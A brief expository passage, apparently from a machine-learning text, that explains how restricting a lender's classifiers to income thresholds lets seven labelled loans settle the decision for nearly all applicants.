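These seven loans are so informative only because the lender has restricted itself to income thresholds. If its family of classifiers allowed exceptions at any income, the same loans would settle the answer for just seven incomes, and nearly all the other applicants would still be in dispute.
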